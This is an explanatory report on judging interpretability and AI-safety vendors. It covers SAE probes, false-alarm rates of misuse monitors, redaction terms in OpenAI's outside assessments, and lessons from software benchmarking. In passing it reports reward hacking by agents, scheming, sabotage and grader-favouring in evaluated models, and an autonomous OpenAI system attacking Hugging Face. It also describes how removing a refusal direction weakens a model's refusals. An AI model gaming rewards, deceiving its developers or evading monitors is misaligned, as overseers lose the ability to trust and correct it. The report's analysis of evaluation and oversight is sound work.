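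Goodfire's researchers wrote that they were surprised when SAE probes beat probes on raw activations for Rakuten, because most earlier work had found the opposite. They suggested several explanations. Their probes were trained on synthetic messages and tested on real ones, which may be a larger change than testing on new jailbreaks. The probes also classified single tokens, whereas DeepMind's classified whole prompts. Much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. Their SAE was also relatively small, with 8 times as many features as the model has activations per token, compared with 32 times in most earlier studies.

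Some direct evidence supports language as an explanation. On synthetic data, the SAE probe performed best in Japanese and in mixed text but not in English, the language of the earlier studies. Goodfire cautions that it used different SAEs for each language, so the results aren't strictly comparable. The same experiments are weak evidence against the explanation based on SAE size, because the Japanese SAE had the usual ratio of 32 and its probe still performed best. However, the synthetic messages were similar to the training data, and Goodfire thinks the extra features do most harm when the data differ from it.

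The classifiers also differed. DeepMind limited its SAE probes to a small number of features, while Goodfire's could use all 32,768. Goodfire also tried three kinds of classifier and kept the best for each method, which was a random forest for the SAE probe and XGBoost for the raw activations. Both combine many decision trees. If the researchers chose these classifiers using synthetic messages, the XGBoost probe may have learned quirks of those messages that a linear probe would have missed. Scoring a linear probe on the real messages would test this.

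None of these explanations makes either study wrong. The Rakuten result is more relevant to a company that needs to find names in Japanese messages, and DeepMind's to one that wants to block harmful requests in English. Neither supports a general claim that SAE probes are better or worse than other probes.

Goodfire has also been willing to move away from SAEs. By early 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution, the company's research was shifting from SAEs to the geometry of activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a direction that indicates when an AI agent is cheating on its task. The researchers, one of whom also co-wrote AxBench, found this direction using difference in means.

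### Tests that partly random SAEs can pass

A high score means little if a much worse tool could get the same score. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by creating artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check how many of those features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) found. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, which is a good score by the usual standard. But three of the four found only 7–9% of the true features, and the other found 43%.

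Almost all the features found were common. A customer looking for a rare fault would care more about the features that were missed, and the 71% figure doesn't distinguish common features from rare ones.

On activations from real language models, nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained SAEs with one part fixed at, or kept close to, random values and compared them with ordinary ones:

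| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The concept-detection test comes from SAEBench, a public set of tests for comparing SAEs. A vendor's SAE that scored 0.72 on this test would be only 0.03 ahead of one that never learned part of what SAEs are supposed to learn.

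The constrained SAEs still learned a good deal, so these results don't show that SAE features are no better than noise. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction, so it could still combine 0.8 of the random direction with 0.6 of a learned one at right angles to it (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The other versions fixed one half of the SAE and trained the other half normally.

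A vendor can make its scores more informative by also reporting results from the same test on a partly random version of its tool. This costs little compared with training a commercial SAE. Goodfire has done something similar in its research on individual neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) includes baselines made from random directions.

### A 93% catch rate and its false alarms

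In October 2026, Goodfire reported that its monitors caught 93% of malicious hacking sessions on Kimi K3, one of the most capable open models. The monitors cost about $185 per million exchanges, compared with roughly $200,000 for another method. To judge whether they are practical, a customer also needs their false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions that set off an alarm.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a service handles a million sessions, that 100 of them are malicious, and that the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

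malicious sessions caught = 0.93 × 100 = 93

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. If a person reviews each alarm at an assumed cost of $5, the false ones alone cost about $50,000, or 270 times the $185 for running the monitor on a million exchanges. The other columns in this table follow from the same assumptions:

| Assumed false-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Cost of reviewing false alarms |
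|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 48% | $500 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.5% | $5,000 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | $50,000 |
| 4% | 39,996 | 0.2% | $200,000 |

The catch rate is 93% in every row. At a false-positive rate of 4%, reviewing the false alarms costs as much as running the expensive method on a million exchanges.

A customer could also combine the two methods, running the expensive one only on the 10,092 sessions that the cheap monitor flagged. At $200,000 per million exchanges, or 20 cents each, those checks would cost about $2,000 if each session is a single exchange. The customer would then want to know how well the two methods work together, which a direct comparison of their costs doesn't measure.

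The threshold can also reverse a ranking. A rival monitor might catch only 80% of malicious sessions but have a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It would rank lower on catch rate, but it would find more malicious sessions for a customer whose staff can review only 1,000 alarms. A random 1,000 of the first monitor's 10,092 alarms would contain about nine malicious sessions. The rival would raise only about 180 alarms, so the staff could review them all and find 80. The first vendor might be able to match this by raising its threshold, but its catch rate would then fall below 93%. Vendors should therefore publish catch rates at several false-positive rates, including the low ones that a large service would need.

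False alarms make up a smaller share of all alarms when the behaviour is common. Reward hacking is when an agent earns its reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire's September research found it in 50–96% of runs with three open models, including Kimi K3. Its examples include agents that copied solutions from memory and agents that reasoned about hidden tests, so a narrower definition might give a lower rate. If half of all runs contain reward hacking, a monitor with the same assumed 93% catch rate and 1% false-positive rate would be right about 99% of its alarms. A vendor that tested a monitor with those rates on an even mix of malicious and harmless sessions would get the same 99%, but for a customer with 100 malicious sessions in a million, less than 1% of alarms would be correct.

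Showing that false alarms are rare also takes far more data than showing that a monitor catches most attacks. If a monitor caught 93 of 100 malicious test sessions, its true catch rate would probably be between 86% and 97%, which is precise enough for most purposes. But a monitor that raised no false alarms in 1,000 harmless sessions could still have a false-positive rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms per million harmless sessions. To be reasonably sure the rate is below 0.01%, the vendor would need about 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

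Those sessions also have to resemble the customer's. Staff who test their own company's security ask for much the same things as hackers do, so a monitor tested mostly on recipes and homework could do much worse at a security firm. Length matters too. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which focuses on cyber misuse, found that probes trained on short inputs often did poorly on long ones. Goodfire reduced this problem for Rakuten by splitting messages into pieces of at most 128 tokens, but an AI agent's session can run to millions of tokens.

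## What goes unpublished, and who decides

Goodfire published comparisons in which its Rakuten filter did worse than the alternatives, but outsiders can't tell whether it ran others that it didn't publish. Vendors, like other researchers, publish only part of what they find. Some unpublished findings would embarrass someone, but many stay private for reasons most people would accept. Often the customer or the developer, not the vendor, decides what to publish.

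### Five kinds of private result

Failed experiments are probably the most common kind of unpublished work. A researcher tries a probe on five layers of a model, gets nothing useful from four of them and writes up the fifth. Nobody has to suppress the other four results, because describing them would take a week and attract few readers. A 2014 study by Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed 221 social science experiments and found that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results, largely because researchers never wrote the null results up. Those researchers had no product to sell. A vendor that doesn't write up its failures saves the same week of work and also avoids telling competitors which ideas to skip.

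Customer data stays private mainly to protect the people it describes. Rakuten's shoppers would not want their messages in a public dataset. Because the messages are withheld, no outsider can repeat Goodfire's test on them. Goodfire also avoids a replication that could embarrass it, but privacy alone would be reason enough to withhold the data.

Vendors keep some methods as trade secrets, which protects their investors' money. Goodfire's customers pay partly for techniques they could copy if the company published them. Secrecy about methods can also benefit the public, because a developer can't easily train a model to evade a detector whose workings it doesn't know.

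Developers usually decide whether to disclose findings about their unreleased models. Rivals learn what is coming from a report that a model in training can do something new, and a report that it lies to its testers could hurt its future sales. The public, however, has an interest in disclosure, at least where a model could cause harm inside the company.

Some findings would help people do damage. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that an open model's refusal of harmful requests depends largely on a single direction in its activations. Removing that direction makes the model refuse far less. They published the result, and it has been useful both to researchers and to people who want unrestricted models.

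Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* sets out when the nonprofit will delay or withhold its findings. It separates security vulnerabilities, which have a specific technical fix and could give attackers real help, from behavioural flaws such as flattery or manipulation. For a security vulnerability in a public system, Transluce generally tells the developer first and waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless the two agree on longer. It decides case by case whether to give advance notice of a behavioural flaw, because customers who know about the flaw can choose a safer product and attackers gain little. It may also withhold some of the prompts that expose a weakness, so that a developer can't pass the next test by fixing only the responses to those prompts.

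Such a policy makes it harder to use danger as an excuse for not publishing, since readers can compare each decision with the published criteria. But when Transluce accepts binding confidentiality terms in return for privileged access, those terms take priority over its usual practice, and it promises only to follow the spirit of the policy within them.

### What OpenAI agreed with its assessors

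In September 2026, several frontier developers committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to their training, testing and deployment. OpenAI's promise followed an attack by its autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of early versions of its models before deployment, going back to GPT-4. The four assessments it announced in November give outsiders more access to the company than those evaluations did.

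TechCrunch reported on 16 November that OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire, and that METR and Transluce take no cash. The other terms come from OpenAI and the assessors:

| | Apollo | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Reportedly paid | Reportedly paid | Reportedly no cash | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and desks |
| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
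| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and some staff | Model internals, through Goodfire's platform | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Main audience | The public and OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI and the public |
| Publication | Two reports, after redaction | "Learnings and findings" as work proceeds | Findings, after redaction | One report, after redaction, on released models only |

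Payment from OpenAI isn't a very good guide to how freely an organisation can publish. Apollo reportedly takes OpenAI's money and has criticised it more openly than the others have, while Transluce takes none and accepted the most explicit ban on publication. Four cases are too few to show how payment affects publication in general, but OpenAI's control over access looks at least as important as payment here.

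Both Apollo and Transluce must let OpenAI ask for redactions. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". The rule is useful but hard to enforce, because the evidence for an unfavourable finding will often be confidential too. Suppose Apollo found that OpenAI's monitor missed 30 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage because it ignored one type of log. OpenAI could reasonably ask Apollo not to name the log, since a person or a model might exploit the gap, but it would need a better reason to ask for the number to be removed. If only the log's name were removed, readers would still learn about the 30 misses but would find it harder to judge whether the test was realistic.

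Apollo may tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions and their ability to assess those conclusions. Transluce has a similar right when OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affect its conclusions. These rights matter because, in Dye's model of disclosure, a seller can hide bad news only while buyers can't tell whether it has any. A note in a report that "OpenAI removed the evidence for this finding" at least shows readers that the evidence exists.

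Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety test, Apollo can look for records of the test or ask OpenAI to confirm that it was skipped. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, and it may protect the engineer too. It also gives OpenAI some control over whether true information that appears in no document is published.

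*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles the company published in September, which give developers, including OpenAI itself, time to fix problems before the findings are published. The delay makes sense for a security hole, since early publication would help attackers, but less sense for a model that flatters its users, where it mostly benefits the developer. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a model may have few users left by the time a report on it appears.

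The ban on publishing Transluce's results from internal-only models is harder to justify to the public. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. Suppose OpenAI's tests caught nine in ten deceptive answers from a released model but only four in ten from an internal one. Transluce could publish only the first figure, although the second is more worrying. OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason for the restriction, but Apollo's main argument for embedding evaluators was that some of the worst risks arise inside companies, before release. It is unclear whether Transluce could publish the second figure later if OpenAI released the model.

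The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, so at least one body outside the company's management will see the second figure. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, either directly or through OpenAI's executives. The committee is independent of OpenAI's staff but belongs to the foundation's board, and outsiders can't check how it responds to a report they haven't read.

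Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an audit. In describing it, OpenAI promises publications but doesn't say how many there will be, when they will appear, or what gaps they may describe. If Goodfire's platform missed a fault during a training run, OpenAI's researchers would want to know at once, but neither company would have a commercial reason to tell anyone else. This is normal for a debugging service, and OpenAI may fix more problems because its staff can discuss them freely with Goodfire. The arrangement would mislead only people who assumed that Goodfire had found no faults in a model because it hadn't reported any.

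### How far the access goes

OpenAI said in its September principles that access should let assessors "challenge our assumptions" and reach their own conclusions. Critics doubt that the November terms allow this. NPR reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, called the scopes very narrow and said only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

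This last condition probably harms the assessment more than the missing Slack messages do. An assessor can request a document if it knows what to ask for, but it often relies on employees to learn that. The employees with the most important information may be the least willing to share it once their employer has joined the conversation.

Until OpenAI fired him and two other safety staff, Tomek Korbak was its technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that Altman's promise had been "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak has reason to resent the company, but few people outside it know as much about how it deals with evaluators. Transluce, which has no such grievance, also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

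OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Her statement and the criticism may both be true, since six weeks with an unreleased model's raw reasoning is far more access than outsiders usually get but far less than an employee has.

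Apollo had said that the pilot's terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, went further and said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and said he was disappointed at an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

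The November announcement partly supports each side. OpenAI had divided Apollo's work into two stages, so "initial access" could mean access for the first stage, with more to follow. But OpenAI had promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for that stage, along with monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems had flagged. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI is offering less than it promised. Nightingale reached the same conclusion in a memo and judged the access too limited for Apollo to assess the claims in its remit.

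Apollo was supposed to assess four claims:

- Training did not reward attempts to undermine OpenAI's controls.
- Strong tests do not provoke such attempts.
- Models have not made such attempts during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind them.

With access to part of one model's training, Apollo could disprove the first claim by finding a single task that rewarded such behaviour. It could not confirm the claim, because such a task might exist in the rest of the training or in another model's. It would have little evidence on the other three claims, and to check the third it would need records of how staff use the models. METR's first assessment also covers a single training run, but METR agreed to that scope and can set its own priorities within it. A narrow scope is a problem mainly when people draw broad conclusions from the assessment.

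OpenAI has a political reason to protect the reputation of these assessments. According to Faisal, the company argues that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that hosting groups like Apollo is a better way to keep the industry safe. A public dispute with Apollo weakens that argument and so gives OpenAI a reason to widen access, which is also why Apollo has an incentive to air disagreements publicly.

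### METR's work at Anthropic

Anthropic pledged employee-level access for embedded evaluators before Altman did, and it has worked with METR since before the current programme began. In October 2025, Anthropic published an assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work. In a published review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but objected to parts of the argument. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic has used AI to speed up its own research. NPR reported that the conclusion alarmed people in the field because it suggested that leading companies might be close to using AI to build more powerful models with little human help.

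Most companies would keep their pace of research secret, so the second report is good evidence that METR can publish sensitive findings about a developer that gives it access. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic tolerates unwelcome findings, because the news that AI makes its researchers much faster may frighten regulators but could also impress investors. A METR finding that contradicted Anthropic's claim that its safeguards worked would be a harder test.

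METR has also published conclusions about models that developers haven't released. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information on how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report that drew on its tests of the internal models. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for new releases.

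Readers learn more from this than under a complete ban like the one in Transluce's pilot. But a company whose approval is needed for each disclosure has more control than one that can only object on grounds of confidentiality. It is too early to compare Anthropic and OpenAI fairly, because METR has finished its November report on Anthropic but the embedded work at OpenAI has barely started.

### What vendors have published

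Apollo Research's joint work with OpenAI has produced some results unfavourable to OpenAI. In one project listed by Apollo, the two organisations stress-tested OpenAI's own training against scheming (covert pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend). Another found that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour whatever would score well with the system grading them over the user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI took part in this research and allowed its publication, which suggests that developers don't always suppress bad news about their models.

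Other findings from Apollo reach the public through system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists its July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, which covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the model with earlier pre-release versions. The developer controls the system card, but readers can more easily notice discrepancies when the assessor also publishes the findings on its own site.

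Goodfire publishes many of its negative findings in papers and posts about something that worked, such as the Rakuten filter and the hallucination system, so customers have to read past the announced success to find them. Google DeepMind made its negative results on SAEs the main subject of a post. It doesn't sell SAEs, so doing this carried less commercial risk.

Releasing a tool makes selective reporting less of a problem, because outsiders can run the tests the vendor skipped. In January 2025, Goodfire released SAEs for one layer of each of the two Llama models Ember offered. Anyone with enough computing power could then compare those SAEs with simpler methods, as AxBench did with DeepMind's public SAEs for Gemma.

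Even a paying customer may not be free to publish what it finds. Makers of database software have long used licences that forbid customers to publish test results without consent, and an interpretability vendor could do the same. Goodfire negotiates its large research projects privately, so outsiders don't see the terms. No dispute over such clauses seems to have become public in this market, perhaps because vendors don't use them or because customers obey them. Customers also have their own reasons to keep quiet. For example, a retailer that discovers its filter misses one name in ten will want to fix it before telling shoppers.

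There have been rumours that Goodfire is hiding research, which the company denies. Outsiders can learn little from the rumours or the denial. Every research company has unpublished work, so the rumours could be literally true without meaning much, and no practical amount of publishing could prove that nothing remains unpublished.

### What a missing result is worth

Suppose a customer wants to know whether a vendor's SAE probe beats a probe on raw activations, and the vendor has published no comparison. Before checking, the customer thought there was an even chance that the vendor had run one and, separately, an even chance that the SAE probe was better. Assume also that the vendor publishes 60% of its wins and 20% of its losses, which is the same gap of 40 points that Franco and her colleagues found among social scientists. The missing comparison then has three possible explanations:

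| Explanation | Chance beforehand | Chance once the customer finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor never ran the comparison | 50% | 62.5% |
| It ran the comparison, won and didn't publish | 10% | 12.5% |
| It ran the comparison, lost and didn't publish | 20% | 25% |

The other 20% covers the cases in which the customer would have found a published result. The chance that the SAE probe is the worse of the two has gone up a little:

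(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2) / 0.8 ≈ 0.56

So the customer should think slightly less of the product. But there is only a one in four chance that the vendor has an unpublished loss, and a loss can go unpublished because someone was too busy to publish it. To accuse the vendor of concealment, the customer would need more evidence, such as a former employee's account or a draft that included the result.

The numbers change considerably if the customer knows that the vendor ran the comparison. The first row disappears, and the chance that the vendor lost rises to

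0.2 / (0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.67

Customers seldom know what was left out of a vendor's private experiments. Readers of the OpenAI assessments will know more, because Transluce has promised to list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and Apollo can name the questions it could not assess.

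## What happened with software testing tools

Static analysis tools search a program's code for faults without running it. Suppose a bank's software has to lock an account before changing the balance and unlock it afterwards. A programmer adds a line that makes the software stop early when the balance is too low, but forgets to unlock the account first. A static analysis tool follows the possible paths through the code, finds one that locks the account and never unlocks it, and prints a warning with the line number.

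A tool that looks for faults in software misses some and also raises false alarms, for example by warning about a path that the software can never take. No tool can avoid both mistakes on every program, so toolmakers must approximate. Their customers soon notice false alarms, which waste programmers' time, but may never learn about the missed faults.

### What Coverity's customers would accept

Coverity turned an academic research tool into a commercial product in 2002. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) describes what the people who built the tool learned from selling it. By December 2009, about 700 customers had bought licences, covering more than a billion lines of code.

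Sales began with a trial in which a salesperson and an engineer visited the customer, ran the tool on the customer's code in the morning and presented the results in the afternoon. This schedule left them no time to pick out flattering results. The engineer, who had written neither the code nor the tool, had to explain any warning that the customer's programmers asked about.

An interpretability customer could ask for a similar trial on its own model, but the trial would prove less than it seemed to. Bessey and colleagues treat it as almost a law that any reasonable tool will find bugs in a large, previously unchecked program. A customer whose trial turned up twenty real bugs knew that the tool worked, but not whether a cheaper one would have found the same bugs. Likewise, an SAE trained on a new model will produce some features that people can name. Even the partly random SAEs that Korznikov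 and colleagues trained produced some.

Some customers ran their own tests of Coverity's tool. They planted bugs and asked why it had missed them, or checked whether it found a bug that had already caused them problems. The easiest sale was to a team whose software had failed badly the week before, provided the tool found the cause. If it didn't, finding hundreds of other bugs did little to persuade the team.

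False alarms easily caused trouble once they made up more than 30% of warnings, because people began to ignore the tool. Coverity aimed to keep them below 20% of warnings for its established checks. When it had to choose between finding more bugs and raising fewer false alarms, it usually chose the latter. Suppose one version of a check reports 80 real faults and 40 false ones, while a more cautious version reports 50 real and 10 false. A third of the first version's warnings are false, compared with a sixth of the second's. Coverity would probably have sold the second version, leaving its customers unaware of the other 30 faults.

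Customers also labelled warnings as false when they didn't understand them, so Coverity abandoned some kinds of analysis. For many years it left out checks for concurrency errors, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. Bessey and colleagues say these errors were not too difficult to find but were hard to explain to many users. As a result, the commercial product fell behind the research version in some ways. The company's methods for suppressing false alarms, however, became far more sophisticated, because customers didn't need to understand why a warning had been suppressed.

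Even improvements to the tool could upset customers. One company fixed about 1,200 of the 2,400 errors that version 2.4 had found, then upgraded to version 3.6, which found 3,600. The manager was furious that his team's progress had vanished and that Coverity had missed so many errors the first time. Some customers stopped upgrading. Coverity tried to change less than 5% of its results with each release, which ruled out many new techniques. An AI developer that has been telling its board that deceptive answers are falling might be just as unhappy with a better detector that finds more of them.

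This is stronger evidence than anything public about interpretability vendors, because the people who made the decisions say that customers' reactions changed what they sold. But it comes from one company and includes no count of the faults that customers missed as a result. The customers' preferences were also reasonable, since nobody fixes a bug because of a warning they don't understand.

Interpretability vendors also have to explain their results to the people who decide whether to pay. Suppose a vendor traces a model's bad medical advice to dozens of neurons that interact across several layers, and also finds one feature, labelled "overconfidence", that accounts for a fifth of the problem. The single feature is much easier to sell. This puts pressure on vendors to drop methods that customers can't follow, though there is no public evidence that any vendor has done so.

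### Bans on publishing test results

Customers who test a product can help other buyers only if they are free to publish what they find. Makers of database software began to restrict this in the 1980s, after David DeWitt and two colleagues at the University of Wisconsin compared several databases and published the results, naming the products. Oracle's was very slow. DeWitt later told Dyck (2002), in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, had phoned the head of his department and said, "You have to fire this guy". The university kept him. Oracle and most of its competitors, though not IBM, added a clause to their licences that banned customers from publishing test results. People in the industry call this a DeWitt clause.

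DeWitt writes in *The Wisconsin Benchmark* that his tests had an effect mainly because he used real names. Vendors responded with their own numbers and fixed the weaknesses he had exposed, and the large differences between products gradually disappeared. He and his colleagues then became more cautious and tested only one system in each of their next two benchmarks. Vendors ignored both, and he concluded that "being gun shy was a mistake". A publication ban can therefore deprive customers of a better product as well as the information they need to choose one.

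These bans are still in use. A licence from Oracle (2025), distributed through a reseller, forbids customers to publish benchmark results without written consent. For cloud services, Oracle's *General Terms* forbid customers even to run benchmark tests unless the service's specifications allow it. An interpretability vendor that hosts its tools on its own servers could impose the same restriction. Such terms are common enough that a buyer learns little from finding them in a contract. Moran (2003), in *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause*, quotes a similar ban from Microsoft and says Sybase had one too.

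A few vendors have dropped their DeWitt clauses, which bar customers from publishing benchmark results without permission. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) blames such clauses for the many published comparisons of anonymous systems. According to Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking*, PlanetScale, which sells cloud databases, now lets customers publish tests of its finished products if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test and let PlanetScale test the customers' own products and publish the results. An interpretability vendor could adopt the first condition unchanged. The second would mostly affect competitors and might discourage them from publishing unfair comparisons.

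New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued Network Associates over its ban on unapproved reviews. The company sold McAfee antivirus software and a firewall called Gauntlet. In a notice on many of its discs and on its download page, it told customers not to publish reviews or disclose test results without its approval. In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion reviewed Gauntlet and five other firewalls, apparently after the company had refused permission. Gauntlet did poorly, and the company protested, quoting the notice.

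Spitzer won in January 2003, but on narrow grounds. The ruling, published by FindLaw as *People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*, was based on the notice's reference to "rules and regulations". The company's licence agreement contained no ban and was, by its own terms, the entire contract. The judge, Marilyn Shafer, found that customers might therefore think the restrictions came from the law or some outside body. She prohibited that wording and ordered the company to tell the attorney general 30 days before it restricted publication again. Spitzer had asked for a penalty of 50 cents a copy, but she set none because nobody had yet counted the copies sold with the notice.

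The ruling didn't make publication bans illegal. A company that stated one plainly in its contract would not be misleading customers in the way Shafer described. Oracle's terms show that vendors still use such clauses more than twenty years later. A customer that wants to publish its tests of an interpretability tool should make sure the contract allows it before signing.

### Benchmarks that vendors run themselves

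Once licences stopped customers from publishing, results had to come from the vendors, as DeWitt and Levine, in *Not just correct, but correct and fast*, point out. In 1985 the database researcher Jim Gray had published a test that imitated deposits and withdrawals at a bank. Vendors used it in their advertising, but often dropped the requirements that slowed their systems down. Eight companies formed the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in 1988 to bring this under control. Shanley (1998), in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, tells its history from the inside, and most of the council's rules came in response to a particular abuse:

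| Problem | The TPC's response |
|---|---|
| Vendors left out parts of the test and of the system's price | A standard test in 1989, with a public report of all the test data |
| Companies disputed rivals' results, but nobody could rule on them | A board to hear challenges, set up in 1990–91 |
| Advertisements went further than the results | Fair-use rules in 1991, with fines for major violations |
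| A consulting firm accused Oracle of adding a feature only to raise its score | A ban on such features in 1993, and compulsory audits before publication |

Oracle responded to the accusation by saying that it had followed the written rules, and Shanley grants that it had a point. The TPC never decided whether the feature had any real use. Oracle chose not to test the feature against the new rule and withdrew its results by October 1994. The council could still punish a large member fifteen years later, when it fined Oracle for advertisements in The Wall Street Journal and The Economist, according to TPC's *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation* (2009). The advertisements claimed victory over IBM based on a result that Oracle planned to announce seven weeks later.

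The TPC was less successful at making scores reflect what customers needed. The best score on its first test rose 111-fold, but Shanley admits that real performance improved by less, partly because vendors had learned to game the test. According to DeWitt and Levine, ten years of competition over simple banking transactions let most vendors neglect complicated queries. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which effort moves to the tasks that people measure. Customers who repeated the tests hardly ever matched the vendors' numbers, and Gray jokingly described salespeople's figures as upper limits on a product's performance.

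Interpretability vendors could set up a similar council and have auditors check their comparisons before publication. It would probably be weaker, because the database companies watched each other closely and had the money to challenge false claims, whereas Goodfire has no specialist rival close to its size. Running a TPC test also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which could use up most of what Wisent, one of Goodfire's small rivals, had raised by 2025.

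### Tests by neutral organisations

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has organised six Static Analysis Tool Expositions (SATEs). NIST supplies programs, toolmakers run their own tools on them and send back the warnings, and NIST analyses those warnings. Christey (2008), an evaluator of the first SATE, insisted in *Re: The Static Analysis Market and You* that it was not a scientific experiment and that its human judgements were "neither reliable nor repeatable".

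Later rounds improved, but finding suitable programs remained difficult. According to Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023), in *SATE VI Report*, a good test needs realistic code, known faults, and enough faults to support statistical conclusions. The usual sources of test programs each lack one of these:

| Test material | Realistic code | Known faults | Enough faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large programs in everyday use | Yes | No | Yes |
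| Publicly reported faults in one program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Artificial programs | No | Yes | Yes |

The organisers of the previous round had written in *Evaluating Bug Finders* that a test with all three was out of reach.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) created Juliet, the largest artificial collection in NIST's reference library. Its first version had about 60,000 small test cases covering 177 types of weakness. When the NSA ran nine tools on Juliet, their results differed significantly, and their ranking depended on the type of weakness. The faulty code comes with matching correct code, so a tool that flagged everything would be right half the time. NIST therefore also calculates a score that gives credit for finding a fault only if the tool does not flag the matching correct code. Researchers who test interpretability tools on models with planted behaviours could score the tools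 the same way, using a matching model without the behaviour.

For the sixth exposition, Delaitre and colleagues collected 49 real faults from the bug tracker of Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, and planted 26 more. Across the exercise, tools found simple faults more readily than complex ones. They also found planted faults at a different rate from real ones, which the researchers took as a sign that the planted faults needed to be more realistic. This is a reason for caution about planted-behaviour tests of AI models, because convincing faults were difficult to plant even in a real program whose faults had well-understood causes.

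Even 49 real faults are too few to rank tools with confidence. If one tool found 10 of them and another found 15, the second might be no better, because the first tool's true detection rate on faults of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 34%.

GrammaTech, which sells a static analysis tool, was one of the competitors and also helped to build the test. It supplied the software that planted 30 faults in SQLite, a database program. Delaitre and colleagues disclose this and say it gave GrammaTech's tool no particular advantage, because the company had developed the two products independently. NIST could hardly have avoided toolmakers altogether, since few other people know how to plant realistic faults in large programs.

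Delaitre's team told readers not to use the results to rate or choose tools, and advised customers to try tools on their own code instead. The toolmakers had run their tools in 2018 and 2019, so some findings were probably out of date by the time the report appeared. But several toolmakers said that customers had demanded they take part, which gave them a reason to advertise the outcome. According to a press release on PresseBox, a tool called Astrée reported all 18,954 faulty places in its Juliet tests. That result is impressive, but Juliet's programs are small and artificial, so it doesn't show how useful Astrée would be on Wireshark. The release also says Astrée found thousands of faults that Juliet's creators hadn't intended, so Juliet's own list of faults was incomplete.

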